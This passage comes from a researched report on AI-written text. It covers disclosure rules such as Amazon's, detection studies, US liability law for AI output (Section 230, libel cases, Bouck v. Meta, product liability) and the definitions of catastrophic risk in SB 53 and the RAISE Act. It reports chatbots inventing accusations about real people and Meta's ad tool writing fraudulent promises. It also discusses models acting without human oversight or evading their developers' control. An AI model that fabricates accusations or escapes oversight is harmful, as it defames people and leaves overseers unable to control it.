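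*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI edited each word of a text, and how heavily. Given one edited word and one untouched word, it ranks the edited word higher about 88% of the time. On Saha and Feizi's texts, the overall score rose from 0.085 to 0.317 as the requested polishing went from slightest to heaviest. The score also rises when AI edits a human text further and falls when a person edits an AI text. Ruth's page therefore starts near zero and climbs, while Tom's starts high and falls. Somewhere in the middle the two pages get the same score, so the score can't show whether the person or the AI wrote first in the cases where a rule based on that order is hardest to apply.

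AI editing and AI generation seem to leave different kinds of trace in a text, not just different amounts of the same kind. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human and AI-generated texts with 273,420 AI-edited ones, using 14 simple measures of style such as variety of vocabulary. These measures separated edited from generated text almost perfectly but were weaker at telling edited text from untouched human writing. EditLens had the opposite strengths, and averaging the two methods' scores worked well for both tasks.

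But all of their edited texts began as human writing. They tested Ruth's route many thousands of times and never tested Tom's.

### Finding out who went first

The study by Li and colleagues is the closest thing available to a check of Amazon's rule. They sorted texts into four classes: human, AI-generated, human text polished by AI, and AI text edited to disguise its origin. Their detector, RACE, uses the rhetorical links in a text to identify the drafter and the wording to identify the editor. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it recognised 84% of the polished human texts and 75% of the disguised AI texts.

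Suppose Amazon ran RACE on 10,000 books, of which 1,000 began as AI drafts that their authors reworked. At those rates, it would catch about 754 of the reworked drafts and wrongly accuse 90 other authors, so roughly one accusation in nine would be false. These estimates are optimistic, because RACE works less well on novels than on the kinds of writing it was trained on. When Li and colleagues trained it on research abstracts, essays and news and tested it on creative writing, its average detection rate over the four classes fell from 83% to 31%. If the rate for reworked drafts fell that far, more than a fifth of the accusations would be false and most authors who reworked AI drafts would go undetected.

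Li and colleagues advise against acting on RACE's output without manual checks. They did not test longer chains, in which a text goes back and forth several times. I think an author who disguises AI text to fool a detector is not much like Tom, who rewrote his scene because he thought it was bad.

### How often people disclose

Amazon's guideline pages do not show what authors declare, so people outside the company cannot easily tell how many comply. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the Pangram AI-text detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon and released between January 2023 and March 2026. It flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20% of the novels and a smaller share in another 17%. None of the books told readers whether it contained AI text.

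These figures don't prove that authors widely broke the rule. Authors could have told Amazon privately, which is all Amazon requires. Some of the books came out before the rule existed. Some of the flagged authors, particularly in the group with less AI text, may have used AI to polish their own drafts and had nothing to declare. The figures do show that buyers can't tell how a self-published novel was written from the lack of an AI disclosure.

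The pattern is similar in newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI.

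Some of these researchers also work for Pangram Labs, but false alarms on purely human writing cannot explain the result. The detector flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost nobody had a chatbot. Light polishing by AI is a more plausible complication, and Russell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell what AI did in a mixed article.

The disclosure rate of seven out of 200 is weak evidence of dishonesty, because 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI, so most of the reporters broke no published promise. It does show that very little disclosure happens when nobody asks for it.

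Some writers could not have disclosed the use of AI even if they had wanted to. In one *Calexico Chronicle* article, the detector classed everything as human-written except a quotation about planting trees at schools, which someone had apparently produced with AI before sending it to the reporter.

### What a label costs an honest writer

A writer who labels a work "AI-generated" can expect readers to think less of it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises the experiments. In one, 565 people rated identical paintings labelled either "AI-generated" or "human-created". They liked the paintings with the AI label less and found them less beautiful, novel and meaningful. In a series of 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, participants trusted people less if those people disclosed using AI, whether or not the participants already suspected it.

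So the label does damage apart from any fault in the work. Tom, who rewrote every sentence, would get the same label as someone who pasted in a chapter unread. Readers seem to care about the difference when they can see it. Russell and colleagues cite survey results in which 19% of people were comfortable with AI-generated news and 30% with news of mixed authorship. They also cite research in which labels often failed to make a text less persuasive, so a label may not protect readers from being misled.

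Not disclosing AI use also carries a risk, because readers guess. Dibia went through 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% of them accused the book of being AI-written. The share was nearly 6% for gardening books and 35% for books about generative AI, though the latter is only 13 of 37 reviews. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for dull prose. In the experiments Dibia cites, people trying to spot AI-written self-descriptions were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

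Writers have an incentive not to disclose AI use, because those who do are certain to be penalized, while those who stay silent are penalized only if someone guesses. Such guesses may also penalize writers who never used AI. Labels then appear mainly on books by scrupulous writers, so readers can infer little from a missing label.

Amazon's private declaration avoids much of this. If no reader sees it, Tom loses little by admitting he used AI, so he has less reason to lie. But readers then don't learn from the declaration whether he used it.

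### Declaring without detection

Tax collection suggests that disclosure rules can be enforced without accurate detection, although Huang and colleagues write that honest disclosure "can only be verified, and therefore enforced, when accurate detection is available". A tax office cannot see the cash that a plumber takes, and nothing in his tax return reveals it. The office has him sign a declaration, can ask for his records, and punishes him if the declaration turns out to be false. Many people cheat, but the system still raises a great deal of money.

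The arithmetic is simple. Let *L* be what a writer expects to lose by declaring, *F* what she loses if somebody proves her declaration false, and *p* the chance of that happening. Telling the truth pays when *p* × *F* is greater than *L*. If a public label would cost a book a tenth of its sales, and the punishment is that the shop removes the book and she loses all of them, then lying pays unless the chance of proof is above one in ten. Raising *F* works as well as raising *p*, so weak detection is not fatal. (Some people would tell the truth anyway, as some taxpayers do.)

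Amazon has part of this process in place. It can reject or remove a book and can ask for more information before putting one on sale, and the publisher can appeal a removal. Even a mediocre detector is helpful if Amazon responds to a flag by asking the publisher a question instead of deciding the case. Ruth could answer with a dated draft in her own words. A false alarm would then lead to some correspondence, which is annoying but tolerable.

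Evidence can also come from outside the text. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a romance author who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a single year, which is suspicious even without analysing the prose. They also report that Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found it largely AI-generated, a far heavier loss for an author than a label. The US Copyright Office already relies on applicants' declarations, and it learned of Jason Allen's use of AI from news coverage, not a detector.

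The comparison with tax is imperfect because tax offices do not rely on taxpayers' honesty for most wages, which employers also report. The nearest equivalent for books would be a record from the company whose model wrote the draft, such as the marks the EU now requires or a log of how the file was created, but Amazon does not ask for either in its guidelines.

The other difference is that the plumber knows what he earned. A penalty for a false statement is fair only if the person could have known it was false, and a novelist whose chapter went back and forth with a model five times may not know whether AI "created" it. For newspapers, Russell and colleagues propose a rule that is easier to apply. The paper would publish a list of which uses need no disclosure (such as grammar checks), which need it (such as summaries and deeper rewrites) and which are forbidden, and reporters would keep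 notes as they go. Under such a list, both Ruth and Tom would have to disclose. Under its present wording, Amazon can fairly threaten removal when somebody generates a whole novel and denies it, but it would be harsh to do so when a writer was unsure which of the two definitions described her chapter.

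## Who answers for harm: US platform immunity and civil liability

Amazon's rule governs what a writer tells Amazon. If the book libels someone, the writer is the obvious person to sue, but the victim may also want to sue the company whose model helped write it, because the company has more money and its model may have produced the libel. In the United States, the first obstacle to suing the company is often a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for what other people say.

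### Responsible "in whole or in part"

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a website, social network or other online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta, which owns Facebook. The protection does not cover information that the service itself provided, and the Act counts anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information as a provider of it.

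Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a libellous message on one of its boards. The court reasoned that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by deleting other messages for bad taste, so a service that ignored its boards entirely would have been safer. Congress wanted services to be able to remove offensive posts, and do some editing, without becoming liable for everything they left up.

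Almost every website does something to what its users post, so courts had to decide how much involvement makes a site a co-developer of that content. The leading decision is *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. It required every subscriber to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and to choose preferences on the same subjects from menus. It then used the answers to decide which listings and emails each subscriber saw. Fair housing groups sued, arguing that this violated housing discrimination laws.

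The court judged each part of the site separately. The company had no immunity for the questions, because it had written them. It also had none for the profiles, the search system and the emails, because it had required subscribers to supply the information and had designed the system to use it. But it was immune for what subscribers wrote in a blank "Additional Comments" box, where some asked for a housemate of a particular race, because it published the comments as written and had not encouraged such requests.

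The court held that a website develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Providing "neutral tools", which users can turn to lawful or unlawful ends, is not enough. In the court's example, a site operator who corrects the spelling of a user's message or trims its length stays immune, as long as the edits have nothing to do with what makes the message unlawful. But an operator who removes the word "not" from a message saying that somebody "did not steal the artwork" is not immune, because the edit turns an innocent message into a libel.

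This test is close to the line between assistive and generative use, but not identical to it. The court looked at what an edit did to the harmful part of the message, not at the edit's size. A tool's maker would keep immunity after the tool added a cheerful paragraph to a libellous letter, but could lose it if the tool deleted the word "not" and made a sentence libellous. Claude Haiku made this second kind of edit when it corrected a student's grammar and reversed the student's point about self-driving cars. If the sentence had been about a named person, calling the tool a grammar checker would have given its maker little protection.

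Three of the eleven judges dissented from the main part of the decision. They objected that the majority had confused whether the site was immune with whether it had broken housing law, and had given websites "no bright lines". The first objection has some merit, since nobody can say whether an edit contributed to the illegality without knowing what would be illegal. But under the dissenters' reading, a website could have steered customers away from homes in a way that an estate agent could not. The majority answered the second objection by saying that courts should decide close cases in favour of immunity, so that websites do not suffer "death by ten thousand duck-bites".

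### Search results, summaries and chatbot answers

A search result is the easiest case. The engine ranks pages and shows links and extracts, but other people wrote the pages. The court wrote that if somebody searches for a "white roommate", an ordinary search engine has not contributed to any unlawfulness in that person's conduct.

The Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023. The family of a woman killed by terrorists in Paris had sued Google because YouTube recommended Islamic State videos to its users. During the argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that artificial intelligence "generates poetry" and polemics, content that goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting", "and that is not protected". His next words were "Let's assume that's right", so he was setting out a premise for a question to a lawyer. But news outlets reported the remark as his view of chatbots,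 as in the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren’t protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says*.

Gorsuch also doubted the Ninth Circuit's test. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the argument, he said that the statute does not contain the words "neutral tools", that many algorithms aim to maximise profit, and that a neutral rule could still generate the company's own content. The Court sent the case back that May without interpreting Section 230, so his remarks are not binding.

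The verbs Gorsuch quoted come from the Act's definition of an "access software provider", a type of service that Section 230 covers. The list also includes translating content. A company whose model summarises or translates other people's pages could therefore argue that Congress meant to cover its product. Malcolm Stewart, who argued for the US government, answered that the definition only identifies which services may claim protection, and that the protection extends only to information somebody else provided. He said YouTube would be liable if it added its own blurb to a video saying the video showed John Smith to be a murderer.

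An accurate AI summary of a libellous article resembles that blurb. The accusation came from the journalist, but the company's system chose the words. On Stewart's view, the company has repeated the libel and must answer for it. Under the *Roommates* test, the company could reply that it added nothing to what made the article unlawful. A 2025 decision described in law professor Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) is bad for the company. The court held that the data company LiveRamp was responsible for creating the dossiers about people that it offered for sale, although they did not consist only of its own material. Goldman dislikes the court's statement that a service loses immunity if it "shapes" content, which could describe nearly any service.

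| What the service does | Who supplied the harmful part | Does Section 230 protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Links to a libellous page | The page's writer | Yes |
| Corrects the spelling of a libellous post | The user | Yes |
| Removes "not" and creates a libel | The service | No |
| Accurately summarises a libellous article | The journalist, in the service's words | Unsettled |
| Adds a false accusation to a summary | The service | Probably not |
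| Answers a question with an invented accusation | The service | Probably not |

AI summaries that add accusations have already led to court cases. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers of Wolf River Electric cancelled their contracts in 2024, telling the company they had found through Google that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River. If no web page made the accusation either, it is hard to see who other than Google could have provided it. In Germany, which has no Section 230, a Munich court ordered Google in 2026 to stop spreading false claims in its AI summaries, according to the trade magazine Security Management. Google said it would appeal.

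Most commentators think that chatbot answers fall outside Section 230 immunity. They include the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, and, according to Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman. The opposing argument is that a model learns from other people's writing and responds to the user's prompt, so others provided everything in the answer. In a 2023 Lawfare debate, Matt Perault thought the immunity would not apply, while Jess Miers was more sympathetic to the companies. The argument from training data seems weak when a model invents a false accusation, because the articles that may have taught it how to write about embezzlement, for example, did not accuse that person of it.

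### Meta's advertising tools

The clearest rulings on generative tools concern ads for an investment fraud. Swindlers used Facebook and Instagram ads to draw people into WhatsApp investment groups, then persuaded them to buy shares in a small Chinese company that became nearly worthless. The victims sued Meta, and in March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case, *Bouck v. Meta*, on Section 230 grounds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the decision.

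The victims said the swindlers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, which applies generative AI to an advertiser's text and images. They cited an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement aimed at people interested in making 10% a week. It returned some versions that repeated his words and others that included the question "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised steady income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written this without the swindler's inspiration, but concluded that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

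On the same day, Judge Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which victims of the same kind of fraud complained that Meta's algorithms had shown the advertisements to more people. He held that Meta was immune because the swindlers alone had written the lies and Meta had only spread them, using tools that treated all content alike. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026), reports the judge's distinction that a service keeps its immunity if it structures information from its users but not if it creates the information itself.

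The promise of a "proven system" is a good example of a material contribution, because it is a new false statement. Seeborg's reasoning is less convincing where he relies on an earlier case, *Forrest v. Meta*, for the idea that a platform can lose immunity just by improving an advertisement's appearance. A better layout makes a fraud more effective, but so does showing it to more people, which he held was protected. In the terms of *Roommates*, neither makes a true statement false.

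Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that *Bouck* could be read to put anything new that a model writes outside Section 230, so that only text it copies from a source or from the user stays protected. That rule would be simple but broader than the test requires, because a model that rewrites a libellous post in better English produces new sentences without adding any libel.

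Platforms appear to keep their immunity when they use generative AI to moderate content. In *Ryan v. X*, a 2024 decision from the same district, the court held that a platform kept its immunity when it used AI for moderation, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. This fits the purpose of Section 230, since Congress meant to protect the removal of posts.

Congress has done less than the courts. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230 (Fortune, 2025). In September 2025 he and Senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products for liability purposes. In August 2026 Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argued that while Congress talked about reforming or repealing the law, judges had already eroded much of its usefulness.

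In *California v. Meta*, the case Techdirt was writing about, the Ninth Circuit held that a company denied Section 230 immunity by a trial judge cannot appeal until it has defended the whole case. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, Cope (2026) argues that the ruling will hurt small services as well as large ones. The ruling is also in tension with *Roommates*, where the same court wrote that Section 230 must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles" and not just from losing them. An AI company with a respectable argument for immunity may now have to settle before an appeals court hears it.

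### A speaker still has to be at fault

A company without immunity can be sued for libel as a newspaper can, and newspapers win many of those cases. The claimant has to show that the statement reached someone else and that the publisher was at fault. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon found out this was wrong and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings he had seen. It also found that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI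 could have known this answer would probably be false. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its model sometimes made things up and marketed it for research anyway, but the court did not accept this as malice.

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google over 22 answers in which its AI tools linked him to crimes and other misconduct. In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google argued that Starbuck had not shown malice, damage or who received the answers. It did not invoke Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI system's output can be defamatory.

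Starbuck's case for malice is better than Walters's in one respect, because he says he complained to Google repeatedly, including to its legal department, before the 22 answers appeared. A company that receives a specific complaint and does nothing is much closer to knowing that the next answer will be false. Other parts of his case are weak. He says that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 people and that Google deliberately engineered a bias against him, but he got both claims from the chatbot. Google replied that he could hardly rely on the chatbot for these claims while calling it unreliable on everything else. The judge let the claims stand because Delaware requires only that a complaint be possibly true, and because she had no evidence yet about what information the system had about itself. A language model does not normally have access to records of what it has told other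 users, so the figure may well prove unfounded once the two sides exchange evidence.

Both cases involve generative use, and the dispute in each is about warnings, complaints and what employees knew. The Delaware court noted that malice has to exist in the minds of the people responsible for the publication, not just in the organisation as a whole. This rule was already hard to apply to newspapers. When a model writes a sentence that no employee has read, an earlier complaint may be the only practical way to prove that anybody knew.

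### When helping is enough

Section 230 protects a service that only assists a user, as long as the harmful content is the user's. Elsewhere in American law, a person can be liable for helping someone else do wrong. In 1980 a burglar shot and killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor, at his home in Washington. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, did not take part in the break-in, but she had typed letters and kept accounts for the sale of the stolen goods. In 1983 an appeals court held her liable for Halberstam's death because she knew she was part of something illegal and her paperwork helped it succeed.

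Aiding and abetting requires knowing and substantial assistance. The Supreme Court applied Hamilton's case to internet companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), decided the same day as *Gonzalez*. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Antiterrorism Act. The companies knew that Islamic State supporters used their services, and their algorithms recommended the group's videos, but all nine justices ruled for the companies. They held that a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong, and that the less help a defendant gives, the stronger the proof of intent must be. The companies had treated Islamic State like any other user, and their algorithms matched all kinds of content with people likely to watch it.

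Neutrality therefore protects companies here too, but for a different reason. Stewart told the justices in *Gonzalez* that neutrality was irrelevant to Section 230 but "a big part" of aiding and abetting, because a defendant who gives a wrongdoer special treatment is much more likely to be liable. Neutrality seems to fit better there, since whether a tool treats all its users alike is good evidence of what its maker intended but little evidence of who wrote a sentence.

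Knowledge is the harder element for AI companies. Twitter could say that nobody there had looked at a particular post. In *Bouck*, Seeborg thought a jury could find that Meta knew about the fraud, since the advertisements were "facially ridiculous" and had passed its review. One used a well-known Wall Street strategist's name to promise enormous returns, free of charge, in a private chat group. Meta objected that software does much of its reviewing, but Seeborg answered that leaving the job to software did not allow Meta to plead ignorance. He added that Meta may have known even earlier, when a swindler typed the request into its generative tool.

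Goldman finds this superficial, because the judge in effect decided when a machine "knows" something without examining the question. A language model processes every word of every request, so if processing counts as knowing, its maker knows about every fraudulent letter that anyone asks it to correct. Courts usually require more than this, and Seeborg's point depended on the advertisements being absurd on their face. But assistance, which helps protect a tool under Section 230, creates the risk here. A tool that only polishes the swindler's own letter keeps its immunity for the words but may still be giving substantial assistance. Section 230 can, however, block a claim that depends on publishing the user's words, as in *Suddeth*. California's safety law on advanced models also covers assistance by including expert-level help with weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk.

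The Supreme Court has since made it harder to win copyright claims against those accused of helping others infringe. Sony and other music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox Communications, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Court threw out the verdict in March 2026. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, it held that Cox neither induced its customers to infringe nor provided a service tailored to infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* explains that inducing infringement and providing such a service are now in effect the only two ways to be liable for contributing to somebody else's infringement, so knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough.

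Lower courts had long held companies liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. According to the law professor Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the majority in *Cox* seems to have rejected that standard. Material contribution is a separate doctrine from the one in *Roommates*, and Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. Loeb & Loeb's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) reports her objection that a provider could now knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website hosts nothing but illegal copies. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a possible basis for liability and found that Cox had not met its requirements.

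The ruling should help a company whose users paste in somebody else's novel and ask a general-purpose model to restyle it, because the model has many lawful uses and the company has not encouraged this use. The ruling helps less when the model reproduces protected text that the user did not supply. The copyright owner can then accuse the company itself of copying and does not need to show that it helped anyone else infringe.

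### When the product is defective

Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injured somebody, regardless of who wrote the harmful words or what anyone knew. The defect may be in the design or in the lack of a proper warning. American courts often test a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the injury.

Product liability claims over text have traditionally been difficult because the law does not treat words as products. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on the book to pick and eat mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also be a product if it failed to do what it was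 designed to do. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms falls somewhere between the encyclopedia and the chart.

Suing over a product's design has also become the usual way to avoid Section 230. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that claims treating a service as a publisher still face strong defences, while claims about its design or safety features have sometimes proceeded. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued after a fatal car crash, objecting to a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because the filter was the company's own work. In 2026 a Massachusetts court allowed claims about Instagram's design, as Crowell & Moring describes in *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*.

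Defendants reply that design claims are often really complaints about content. After a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google over harm to a young woman's mental health, Meta argued in June 2026 that she had been addicted to other people's posts, not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). A chatbot company cannot easily make this argument, because no other person writes the chatbot's replies.

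Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She claimed that the app was defectively designed for young users and that the company was negligent and failed to warn of the dangers. The company argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words as speech. It did not raise Section 230, Fortune reported in October 2025. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let claims continue against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying a component and of aiding and abetting. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided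 whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

Matthew and Maria Raine brought similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT. They alleged that its design encouraged emotional dependence, that its safeguards were inadequate and that the company had released the model too quickly. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. In its answer that November, it pleaded misuse of the product, breach of its terms of use and Section 230 immunity. No court had ruled on those defences at the time. OpenAI's answer shows that the industry has not conceded that the immunity is useless for chatbots, although some observers had taken Character.AI's silence about it as such an admission.

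The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether they run on a device or over the internet. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or loss of personal data without proving that the maker was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. When judging safety, they consider how a system may change as it learns. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's product can become liable as its manufacturer. The directive covers both spellcheckers and chatbots as software, so its coverage doesn't depend on whether an AI system is assistive or generative.

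Information, however, is still not a product. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that an Austrian newspaper was not liable as a manufacturer when its column on herbal remedies told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader followed the advice. The directive's preamble likewise excludes the content of e-books and media files. If a chatbot gives the same advice, the injured person will argue that defective software produced it, and the company will argue that the complaint is about information. The injured person's description seems better if the system introduced the error itself, and the company's seems better if the system accurately repeated what the newspaper had printed. The directive also does not cover damage to reputation, which remains subject to national laws like the one the Munich court applied.

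### When the system acted on its own

A company might also try to avoid all these claims by arguing that the AI system acted independently, so nobody did the harmful act. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the system "autonomously" caused the harm. Defendants may still dispute that the system caused the harm, show that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another person's fault.

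AB 316 bars both developers and users from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted independently. It does not make anyone liable or decide how to divide liability between them. If a marketing firm asks a model to shorten a rival's product review and the model inserts a false statement, neither the firm that published it nor the developer can use the model's independence as a defense. The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach to hacking in August 2026, holding that under the federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, does the accessing. Techdirt remarked that the difficult part is working out which person.

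### The defendant's dilemma

Together, these rules seem to trap AI companies. A company that calls its system a mere tool invites the claim that the tool is defective. If it argues instead that the system's output is speech and should not be treated as a product, it effectively admits that it is the speaker, and Section 230 protects only those who carry the speech of others. In Garcia's case, which came close to this, Character.AI argued that its output was speech, did not claim immunity, and still had to defend its app as a product.

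Admitting that a system is unreliable often does not expose a company to product liability, because many injuries cannot support a product claim. Product liability does not usually compensate people for lost reputation, so a company facing a libel suit can describe its system as an unreliable tool, complete with warnings, with little risk of a product claim. OpenAI's warnings helped it win against Walters. Even where a product claim is available, the claimant has to prove that a defect caused the injury, and a tool that works properly can still do harm when someone misuses it.

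Being treated as the speaker can also help the defendant. The victims in *Bouck* overcame Section 230 by arguing that Meta had co-written the fraudulent advertisements. Meta then pointed out that people who buy shares because of a defendant's false statements have a securities claim, and that a federal statute bars most large securities suits under state law. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case in June 2026, and a different judge followed him in two similar cases in July. Goldman suspects that the victims will not try again under federal securities law, which sets demanding standards for a complaint.

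A company also does not have to choose one description for everything it does. In *Roommates*, the court treated a single website as the developer of its questionnaire and the passive host of its comment box, and OpenAI pleaded both misuse of its product and immunity for its content in the same document. Both descriptions are accurate for a model that corrects a comma in a user's post, since the system is a tool and the words are the user's. The dilemma is real when a system composes its own replies and a person is physically injured, because the company cannot attribute the words to a user and product liability covers the injury.

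## Misuse: measuring how much help a model gives

Showing that a system only tidied the user's own words helps a company facing a libel suit, but it is a much weaker defence when the user is planning an attack, because there the help itself is the danger. If someone has written most of a plan and asks a model to find the mistake in it, the model may change only one line. This is assistive use, since the user wrote the plan, but that line may decide whether the plan works. A model that generated a long, useless plan from scratch would do far less harm.

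People who work on misuse therefore ask how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the best tools otherwise available. AI companies call this difference uplift.

### What California and New York count as help

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, applies to companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties concern "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development or use of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

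The model must contribute to the incident in one of three ways. It can give "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user. The Act therefore treats helping a person and acting without meaningful human oversight as separate dangers, and it counts help only when it involves one of these four kinds of weapon.

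The Act does not define "expert-level assistance". The words most naturally describe the quality of the help, so it would count whether a beginner or a professor received it. The difference that the help made comes in through "materially contribute", which the Act does not define either. (The phrase is close to the test for platform immunity, but that test concerns what made a piece of content unlawful, and this one concerns deaths and damage.)

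One of the definition's two exclusions covers information in a model's output that the public can also get "in a substantially similar form" from another source, as long as that source is not a foundation model, the Act's term for a general-purpose model. The exclusion is a legal version of uplift, because it compares the model with what a person could have found without it. It plainly covers a model that recites a textbook passage, but a model that gathers scattered facts, puts them in order and answers questions about them has arguably changed their form. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives practical reasons for treating the two differently. It argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website cannot help somebody who gets stuck halfway through a difficult process.

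The other exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. It is easy to mistake this for a general excuse for trivial help. It concerns only combinations with software, and it seems to add little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. (The Act also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.)

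SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The companies choose the thresholds and run the tests, and the law does not forbid a company to release a model that gives dangerous help.

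The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), part of the state's RAISE Act, repeats California's list and its exclusions almost word for word. The definitions take effect on 1 January 2027. Earlier versions of the Act described the link between a model and a harm differently.

| | Bill introduced, March 2025 | Bill passed, June 2025 | In force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
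| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| When the developer answers for what another person did | Its activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely" | They were a "substantial factor", and the harm was foreseeable and preventable | They "materially contribute" to it |
| When the model's own conduct counts | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human intervention" | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |

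The March text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) comes closest to a plain uplift test. By June the Senate had switched to the language of injury lawsuits, making a developer responsible for another person's act only if that act was a probable consequence of what the developer did and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented it. Both versions also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, their term for a catastrophe. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended Act focuses on transparency and reporting instead of restricting deployment.

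The newer wording would suit a court tracing the causes of a disaster. It is less helpful to a company assessing a model before release, when no harm has happened yet. The company can only estimate whether people succeed more often with the model than without it, so in practice it still has to answer the March question, even though the legislature removed that wording.

### A difference and a ratio

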